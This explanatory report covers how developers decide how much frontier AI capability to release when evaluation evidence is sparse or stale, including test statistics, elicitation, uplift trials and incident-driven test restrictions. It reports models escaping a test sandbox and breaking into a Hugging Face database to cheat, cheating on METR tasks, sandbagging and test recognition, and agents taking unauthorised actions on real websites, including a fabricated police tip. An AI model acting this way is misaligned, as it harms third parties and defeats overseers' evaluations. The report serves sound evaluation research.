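# How much AI capability to release when evaluation evidence is sparse or out of date

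## What does a developer decide when it releases an AI model?

The most capable general-purpose AI models can find flaws in software, help plan biology experiments and work through long tasks on a computer. Attackers could use the same abilities, so developers test each new model before deciding who may use it and for what. In June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to make this decision about a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. It announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's own risk rules, but gave uncertainty as one reason for releasing it in phases.

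OpenAI had tested the model on the code of two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox. It found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. The result applied to the conditions the testers tried, which left an ordinary uncertainty, because outside users would bring other tools and ways of working. Doubt about the tests was only one reason for limiting access at first. The US government had also asked for a limited start, and ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 approved customers.

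### The separate choices inside a release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the release decision as whether, how and under what conditions a developer makes a system available. This is broader than the common description of a model as either released or not. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had earlier set out six levels of access, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual access, hosted access, access by API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable access and fully open.

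A single scale of release leaves out whether people can use the model in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of access separately from release, since a model that anyone may download is of little use to someone without the computers to run it. The paper also links the number of people with access to the developer's ability to step in when something goes wrong.

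A developer's most visible choice is who gets access to a model, and it can make this choice separately from which capabilities to make available. Anthropic made the two choices separately in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the public version of its new model, Fable 5, did not answer certain queries about cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic's system passed to a different model. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of the safeguards, and Anthropic intended it for invited institutions doing security work. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos through the programme for these institutions.

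A developer also decides how much the model may do unsupervised. This matters most for agents, models that act on a computer or online instead of only answering questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains GPT-5.6 to ask the user for confirmation before high-risk actions, and lets business customers adjust the rule. It also reports that the new models went beyond what the user intended more often than their predecessor did, though still rarely. A stricter limit is a sandbox, a closed environment from which an agent cannot, for example, post to the internet, but this does not help when the agent's job is to act in the outside world.

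The developer also decides which safeguards to use to make it less likely that a capability turns into harm, and how strict to make them. GPT-5.6 Sol has several layers of safeguards. Training teaches the model to refuse prohibited requests. Classifiers, smaller programs that look for dangerous content, check the answer while the model is producing it. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and suspicious activity can lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but acknowledged that they also got in the way of harmless users.

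### Hosted models and published weights

The developer can adjust all these settings only while it controls the computers that run the model. When it hosts the model this way and users send requests to it, the developer can add a safeguard overnight or shut down the service. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, because the US government had ordered it to suspend all access to them by foreign nationals and it concluded that it could not comply any other way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the shutdown on the day the order arrived. It objected that one narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a commercial product, and apologised to customers for the disruption.

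Nobody could have carried out that order if Anthropic had published the models' weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Anyone who downloads the weights can run, copy and modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that platforms hosting such files can take them down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy. The developer cannot force a correction on people who already have the model. Users can also remove its safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. A developer that publishes weights therefore makes several decisions at once and cannot reverse them. Everyone gets access to every capability, with whatever safeguards each user chooses to keep.

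Developers still have strong reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, small organisations can adapt one to a neglected language or a medical task, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. But a developer must judge whether a model is that weak before publishing it, using the evidence available at the time, and cannot recall the weights if later evidence changes that judgement. Hosting a model does not entirely remove this problem, because a thief who copied the weights would also put them beyond recall. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

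### Use inside the company

Developers use a model internally well before customers see it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them, and predicts that the most advanced systems will be used there first. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's internal code. Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal deployment than about public releases.

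An AI model can affect people outside the company before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable unreleased model, had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Transformer treats the case as a failure of internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, practical work by employees, and availability to outsiders, and requires a safety review before each step to the next. Under that scheme, a sandboxed test belongs to the stage before internal deployment. On either account, the decision to let a model act comes before launch, when the developer has even less evidence.

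### Evaluations, thresholds and the documents behind a release

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In this field, these evaluations mostly test for abilities that could cause severe harm, as the browser exercise did. In a safeguard test, people or programs try to get forbidden help out of the model despite its protections. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI-chip time on automated attacks of this kind before Sol's preview. Developers need both kinds of test because a model with a dangerous ability may be safe enough with strong safeguards, while a weak model may need hardly any.

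OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, consultation with experts, experience with models already in use, and monitoring after release as evidence alongside test scores.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which the developer's obligations change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each type of danger. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a High model, and to do so during development as well if the model is Critical. OpenAI treats Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so the reassuring June statement concerned only the Critical threshold.

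People still have to make the decision at OpenAI, where an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The thresholds can also change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

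Two kinds of document record the reasoning. A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model and what it did about the risks. A safety case goes further by making a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

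Safety cases suit power stations better than language models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the method traditionally relies on conditions such as clear system boundaries and known ways of failing, whereas an AI model's risks shift with fine-tuning, added tools and where it is used. Ziosi and colleagues add that no safety case can exclude risks its writers have not thought of, so a well-built one may create false confidence. OpenAI had nonetheless introduced safety cases by November 2026, and in the same period it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that needed more time to meet the company's standards.

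### Sparse evidence and stale evidence

Evidence is sparse when there are too few tests, or the tests are too weak, to settle whether a model has a given capability. This can happen even when the total number of tests is large. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31. The short tasks provide almost no information about a strong model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical blog post, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which solved 94 percent of the tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its 98 percent on the 82 tasks of under four minutes was predictable.

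Evidence is stale when the results no longer describe the model, its tools, its safeguards or the world in which people use it. In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while people who used Sol through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the July version. Both versions had the same name, so OpenAI distinguished them by month in a new system card. The July test results still described the model in Codex, but they were out of date for the one in ChatGPT.

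The amount of evaluation evidence and its age vary independently, so a developer can have plenty of evidence that is out of date. OpenAI has scores for eight of its models on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, but by July 2026 the scores no longer separated old models from new. GPT-5 scored 57.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. On a newer version for clinicians' work, the same two models scored 46.2 and 60.5. OpenAI judged that the original test, then more than a year old, was nearing the point where remaining differences are noise.

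METR's (2026) evaluation of Sol is the opposite case, since it was dated the day of the preview but was inconclusive. The model cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if those attempts are left out, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these figures as robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models at software and research tasks. METR needs longer tasks and a way to handle cheating, whereas updating an old result may only require running a good test again.

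### Releasing too much and withholding too much

When evaluation evidence is sparse or out of date, a developer can release too much capability or too little. If it releases too much, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the owners of a hacked network. Hugging Face was in that position in July, when it was harmed by models it had not chosen to use. The developer may later face lawsuits and lose trust, but only for harm that somebody traces back to it.

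If a developer withholds too much, customers go without a useful tool and the developer immediately loses revenue. OpenAI said limited access also hurt cyber defenders. This is plausible because its tests suggested that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, so early access would let defenders fix their systems before attackers had equally good help. However, OpenAI sells the model and has an interest in this conclusion. The security expert Alex Stamos made a related point about a competitor's product, Fable 5. After reviewing an analysis of research on the model, he told reporters he had found no risk in it that other public models did not also pose. If he was right, the shutdown did users considerable harm without protecting anyone.

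The harm from releasing a model is also easier to see than the harm from delaying it. A break-in makes the news, while a flaw that a defender missed for lack of a better model usually goes unrecorded. A company under commercial pressure loses sales every day it delays and may never bear most of the harm its model causes, so it leans towards release. An official who can order a shutdown has nearly the opposite incentive, because they are answerable for an attack and barely affected by lost sales.

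Mistakes of excess caution are usually easier to undo. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Customers had been without it for more than two weeks, and some defensive work was presumably delayed or never done, but the model itself was undamaged.

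## Why do evaluations say so little about what a model cannot do?

A developer that wants to release a model widely needs evidence that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities, but tests are much better at showing that an ability exists. If a model produces one working attack on a web browser, the testers know that it can. If it fails a hundred times, they know only that it failed with their prompts, tools and computing budget, and somebody else may do better. In OpenAI's browser exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol did not produce a complete attack, which left it partly open whether the model could.

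A success shows that a model has a capability only if the success is genuine. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that an earlier model, GPT-5.4, could handle software tasks of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes through shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Testers can check a claimed success by looking at what the model did, but they can't check a failure in a similar way, because the attempt that might have succeeded never took place.

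### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding each time it tries a dangerous task. The chance that it fails all *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent, since at any higher rate *n* straight failures would be even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than a couple of dozen trials the bound is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

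After 30 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/30, or 10 percent (the exact formula gives 9.5). After 300 failures and no successes, it is 1 percent. These figures are the highest rates that the testers cannot exclude, not estimates of how often the model succeeds, which may be never.

An attacker can try more than once, and at a success rate of 1 percent, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 attempts with no successes, which is expensive for long tasks. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a single task in some tests of agents can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At $200 an attempt, 3,000 attempts would cost $600,000. An attacker who succeeded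 1 percent of the time at the same price would pay an average of $20,000 per success. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider this cost per success alongside the success rate, since a low rate can still matter if an attacker can afford repeated attempts.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. Few testers have 300 different tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability. They are more likely to have ten tasks and run each one thirty times. The repeats average out the randomness in the model's answers, but if the model fails a task once because it lacks a piece of knowledge, it will probably fail the other 29 attempts for the same reason. Those failures reveal almost nothing about an eleventh task that does not require that knowledge.

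Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per task and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten tasks, thirty repeats each and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to roughly 15. If ρ is 1, they count as ten, and the exact formula gives a bound of 26 percent. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test in which every run failed, because the results do not vary, so they have to assume a value or use one from other tests.

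The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for ways to get more evidence from the same budget. Testers usually repeat every task the same number of times, fixed in advance, so they keep running tasks whose result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a free tool that updates a credible interval, the range that very probably contains the model's true score, as results arrive. The tool stops the runs once that range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking, both for individual tasks and for groups of tasks.

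Pilditch, who works at the institute, tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten repeats of each question. Every evaluation ran to completion while the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the planned runs by 57 to 97 percent. The scores at those points differed from the full scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100. AISI cautions that the reduction may be smaller when testers plan fewer runs.

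These savings apply to ordinary average scores. A test for a dangerous ability may depend on finding one rare success, which is what stopping early is most likely to miss. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop requires an interval one fifth as wide as usual, which in Pilditch's settings means one percentage point instead of five. By the rule of three, that would take at least about 300 independent failures. None of the nine settings triggered this stricter rule, because even the weakest model scored about 5 percent, and Pilditch checked the rule separately. Safety testing benefits mainly indirectly, because evaluators can use the computing time they save on rare and difficult cases.

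### Weak elicitation

The rule of three accounts only for chance. Its bound applies to the model as the testers ran it, and the same model may succeed far more often in a different set-up. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. When testers do too little of it, their results depend on the set-up as much as on the model.

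OpenAI uses the word "harness" for the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model works on a task. A harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed steps may let it finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler harness. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for hacking, the model did better when the harness used compaction, which keeps relevant information available during a long session. Testers who left compaction out would have underestimated the model without seeing any sign of a problem.

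Evaluation results also depend on the computing budget. When AISI raised the limit on one of its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report such a result as a lower bound. AISI has found that fixed budgets particularly underestimate newer models. This is a problem for release decisions because the model being considered is nearly always the newest.

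A model can fail an evaluation for reasons other than a lack of ability. It may refuse a task because of its safety training, or the task may be impossible because a file is missing or a tool keeps crashing. In the results, these failures look the same as inability unless someone reads the transcripts. Evaluations can also overstate a model's ability, for instance when it has seen the answers during training, but this matters less to a developer trying to rule out a danger.

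How much elicitation is enough depends on the claim. To compare two models, evaluators should hold the harness and budget fixed, and OpenAI cites METR's time estimates as a good example. To find out what a malicious user could do with a model, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably build. A developer can go wrong by treating a score from a fixed comparison as the most the model can do. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding tool, so that the test set-up is no weaker than what ordinary customers use. That is a sensible minimum, but a determined attacker may build something better. Results can also go out of date because outsiders keep improving their methods after release.

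### Tests that have become too easy

A test can also lose its value through saturation, when a model passes nearly all of it. If two models both score close to 100 percent, the test cannot show whether one is slightly or far better than the other.

Saturation is a particular problem for tests meant to rule out a danger. Testers cannot stage a real catastrophe, so they choose an easier task that an attacker would also have to be able to do. If the model fails this task despite strong elicitation, it probably cannot do the harder one. If it passes, the developer has a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound, and can neither rule out the danger nor confirm it.

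Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of METR's shorter tasks. Its results show that it can do an hour's programming work, but not whether it can do a week's. Adding more short tasks would not help, and long ones are slow to build and calibrate because skilled people have to complete them first.

Developers who run out of hard tests fall back on weaker evidence, as METR did with Sol. They may also treat the model as dangerous because they cannot show that it isn't.

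### Trials with human participants

For biological weapons, the important question is often what a person can do with a model's help. A model's score on written questions does not measure this, because laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. Researchers can measure it directly by giving some people access to a model, withholding it from others and comparing the results. They call the difference "uplift".

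*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

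The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with the models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

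The interval is so wide because eight weeks of laboratory work with 153 people produced only nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, a difference large enough to detect with 150 people. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

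Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is useful evidence against a very large effect for these novices with these AI models, but weak evidence about more skilled users. The AI group had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of them never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case, and the AI models they used had successors by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

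*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a quite different result from a trial in which novices answered biology questions and solved coding problems on computers, with or without AI. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy showed no such gain on a long written virology exercise, possibly because everyone had received the key research paper.

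The two trials do not contradict each other, because finding the right answer on a screen is only part of making something in a laboratory, and the first group of novices found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The on-screen trial is cheaper and gives a clear result, but on a question less relevant to a release decision. The laboratory trial is more relevant, but its result was still uncertain after eight weeks, and a developer with a release date a few weeks away cannot run one.

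### Short testing periods

Outside evaluators often get much less than eight weeks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies model capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

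Lack of time makes the other problems worse, because evaluators have fewer days to build a good harness, repeat the runs, and read transcripts for refusals and broken tasks. Cutting this work short tends to make a model look weaker than it is, so a rushed evaluation is more likely to miss a danger than to report one that isn't there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate the terms of outsiders' access to a model. Evaluators can publish how long they had, as SecureBio did, so that readers can give a rushed result less weight.

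### Models that recognise a test

These problems would exist even if a model always performed as well as it could. But a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. It may follow the rules more carefully, which mainly distorts tests of behaviour. It may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging directly threatens capability evaluations, because extra tools and computing time do not help if the model is deliberately underperforming.

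Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. According to OpenAI, Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove the tested abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100 percent on two sets of questions and 99.6 percent on a third task. But Apollo also read the model's written reasoning, and in 52 percent of these samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. It found no such signs in the comparison samples. A model that suspects a test of honesty has a reason to answer honestly, so the high scores are weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5 would act without that suspicion.

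Researchers disagree about how serious the problem already is. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve any goal beyond the task itself. If Mallen is right, deliberate underperformance probably explains few of today's failures. But the evidence for his view also comes from tests and transcripts, and it gets weaker as models get better at noticing tests.

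### Tests that can cause harm

Testers who want to know whether a model can hack have to switch off the safeguards that ordinary users encounter, because otherwise they would learn only that the safeguards work. The version they test, often in thousands of runs, is therefore more dangerous than the one the public gets.

In 2026 several of these tests affected real systems. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, the earliest from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that the disclosures raised new questions about how AI companies secure their testing environments. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised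 actions on the internet during its own testing of the model.

The incidents showed that models could get into real systems, but they also interrupted the planned tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported at the end of August that the company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added protections. Both had since resumed under stricter rules. By default, a cyber evaluation now has no internet access. The instructions must state what the model may and may not touch, and a monitor must end the run if the model goes beyond those limits.

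Anthropic had good reasons for these rules, but they leave testers with less information. A model in a sealed environment cannot look things up or download tools as an attacker's agent can, so its score may understate what it could do outside. A run that the monitor ends early is inconclusive, and testers who count it as a failure will underestimate the model. Detailed instructions about the limits of an exercise also make it easier for the model to recognize that it is in one. Anthropic allows tests that need the internet if testers can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.

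In October Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that the company had found unintended actions on real websites, including in work unrelated to hacking. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents and their real-world impact minimal. The police objected that it had taken two months to find and report the tip.

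According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the suspension was to last until Anthropic could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The company also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. But customers' agents work on live websites every day, so during such a suspension the developer has to judge how a model will perform there from tests that exclude the live web.

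### An invented example: one score, two upper bounds

The amount of evidence can change a decision even when the measured capability stays the same. Suppose a company measures a model's hacking ability at 80 on a scale where 100 is the limit threshold, the level the model must not pass under the safeguards in place. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the company repeated the evaluation with a new sample of tasks, is 5 if the data are good and 10 if they are sparse.

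To get the one-sided 95 percent upper bound, the company adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate:

| Invented example | Estimate | Standard error | Upper bound | Distance to the limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good data | 80 | 5 | 88.2 | 11.8 |
| Sparse data | 80 | 10 | 96.5 | 3.5 |

Sparse data leaves the company with less than a third as much room below the limit as good data would. To move from the second row to the first, the company would have to halve the standard error, which takes about four times as many independent trials.

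The standard error in this invented example measures only sampling error. It does not include error from weak elicitation, which more trials in the same harness would not correct. If a poor harness had understated the model's ability by 5 points, the corrected upper bound would be 93.2 with good data, which is below the limit, and 101.5 with sparse data, which is above it.

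## How does evaluation evidence go out of date?

Evaluation results can go out of date when the model, its tools, its safeguards, the outside world or the test itself changes. An old result can then understate or overstate how dangerous the model is now.

### Better tools and larger budgets for the same model

A model can become more capable long after its main training ends. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls the methods for doing this "post-training enhancements". These methods include better prompts, tools such as a web browser, programs that organise the model's work into steps, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

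Davidson and colleagues compared gains on different tests by estimating how many times as much training computation a model would have needed to do equally well without the enhancement. This ratio is the "compute-equivalent gain". Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. For example, a fairly small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat GPT-3 on questions about facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The fine-tuning for such enhancements typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

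These estimates came from results in other papers, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one. A large gain in arithmetic does not carry over to every task. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect directly in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, which gave an attacker an open model and eight hours on a high-end AI chip. The attacker could repeat failed attempts, allow more steps, rewrite the prompt, retrain the model on its own successes or redesign its workflow. This raised the success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent over the starting level, without help from a stronger model. The exercises came from a competition for high school students, but the attacker also had very little computing time.

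Some of the largest gains have come from letting a model work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A run with the higher limit costs only around $10 on average, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports joint work with the security firm Irregular.

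Even a test with a sensible token budget goes out of date as tokens get cheaper. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, which takes it past a danger threshold. That is about five percentage points per doubling. An attacker with a fixed amount of money would gain that much each time the price of tokens halved, and the developer's old result would understate the attacker's success rate by the same amount.

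The effect depends heavily on the kind of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly:

| Test | Usual token limit | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
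| FrontierMath (12 hard mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in programming were small partly because the limits were already high. On HealthBench, however, a computing budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying out an attack. If so, results on hacking should go out of date faster than results on answering medical questions.

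Changing the harness has less consistent effects. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a small working memory and compared two ways of managing it. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded when the model got stuck raised the number of programming tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code.

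But many such comparisons rely on a single run, and scores vary between runs even when nothing has changed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs. Where they had enough data to put an upper limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13 percent of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. But one harness, OpenCode, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another.

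Developers therefore can't assume that every new tool makes an old result too optimistic. That risk is greatest when the original set-up limited the model's performance, as the small working memory did in Lewis's experiment.

How quickly a result goes out of date also depends on how many attempts the testers allowed. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) compared harnesses before and after automatic optimisation. On a test of legal classification, optimisation raised the success rate on a single attempt by 25 percentage points, but the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts by only 3. Most of the gain came from tasks that the model could already solve occasionally. A result from many attempts per task should therefore stay accurate for longer than one from single attempts. But a better harness sometimes makes a new task possible. In one example, the old harness failed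 in all 128 attempts to find the document needed to answer a question. With an improved search step, the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts.

All these gains are for a fixed model, and developers should distinguish them from progress between models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. AISI gave every model the same 10-million-token limit on a simulated 32-step attack. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

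The rate of 14 points a year matters when a developer uses one model's test results as evidence about its successor. Adding it to an old model's score would be a mistake, because a new model does not change what an older one can do. The measured rate also depends on how many tokens the model can use per task. AISI found that the recent trend in hacking ability was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

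### Updates and learning during use

Developers often update a model without changing its name. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a practice network that imitates an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the network used for ordinary office computing. McFadyen and colleagues report that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's practice networks. Anyone who relied on the earlier failure would have underestimated what the later version could do.

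AISI found that new models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set of tests. If an update weakens a dangerous ability, the old result overstates the risk.

An update of this kind happens on a particular day, and the developer can test the new version first. A model that kept learning from its users would change without that chance to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Under current practice, the developer trains CodeBot, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it, and the weights stay fixed until the next tested version. If CodeBot kept learning, its weights would change whenever users accepted, rejected or corrected its suggestions. The memory feature in today's chatbots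 only looks up stored information and leaves the weights alone. A developer can delete a stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights.

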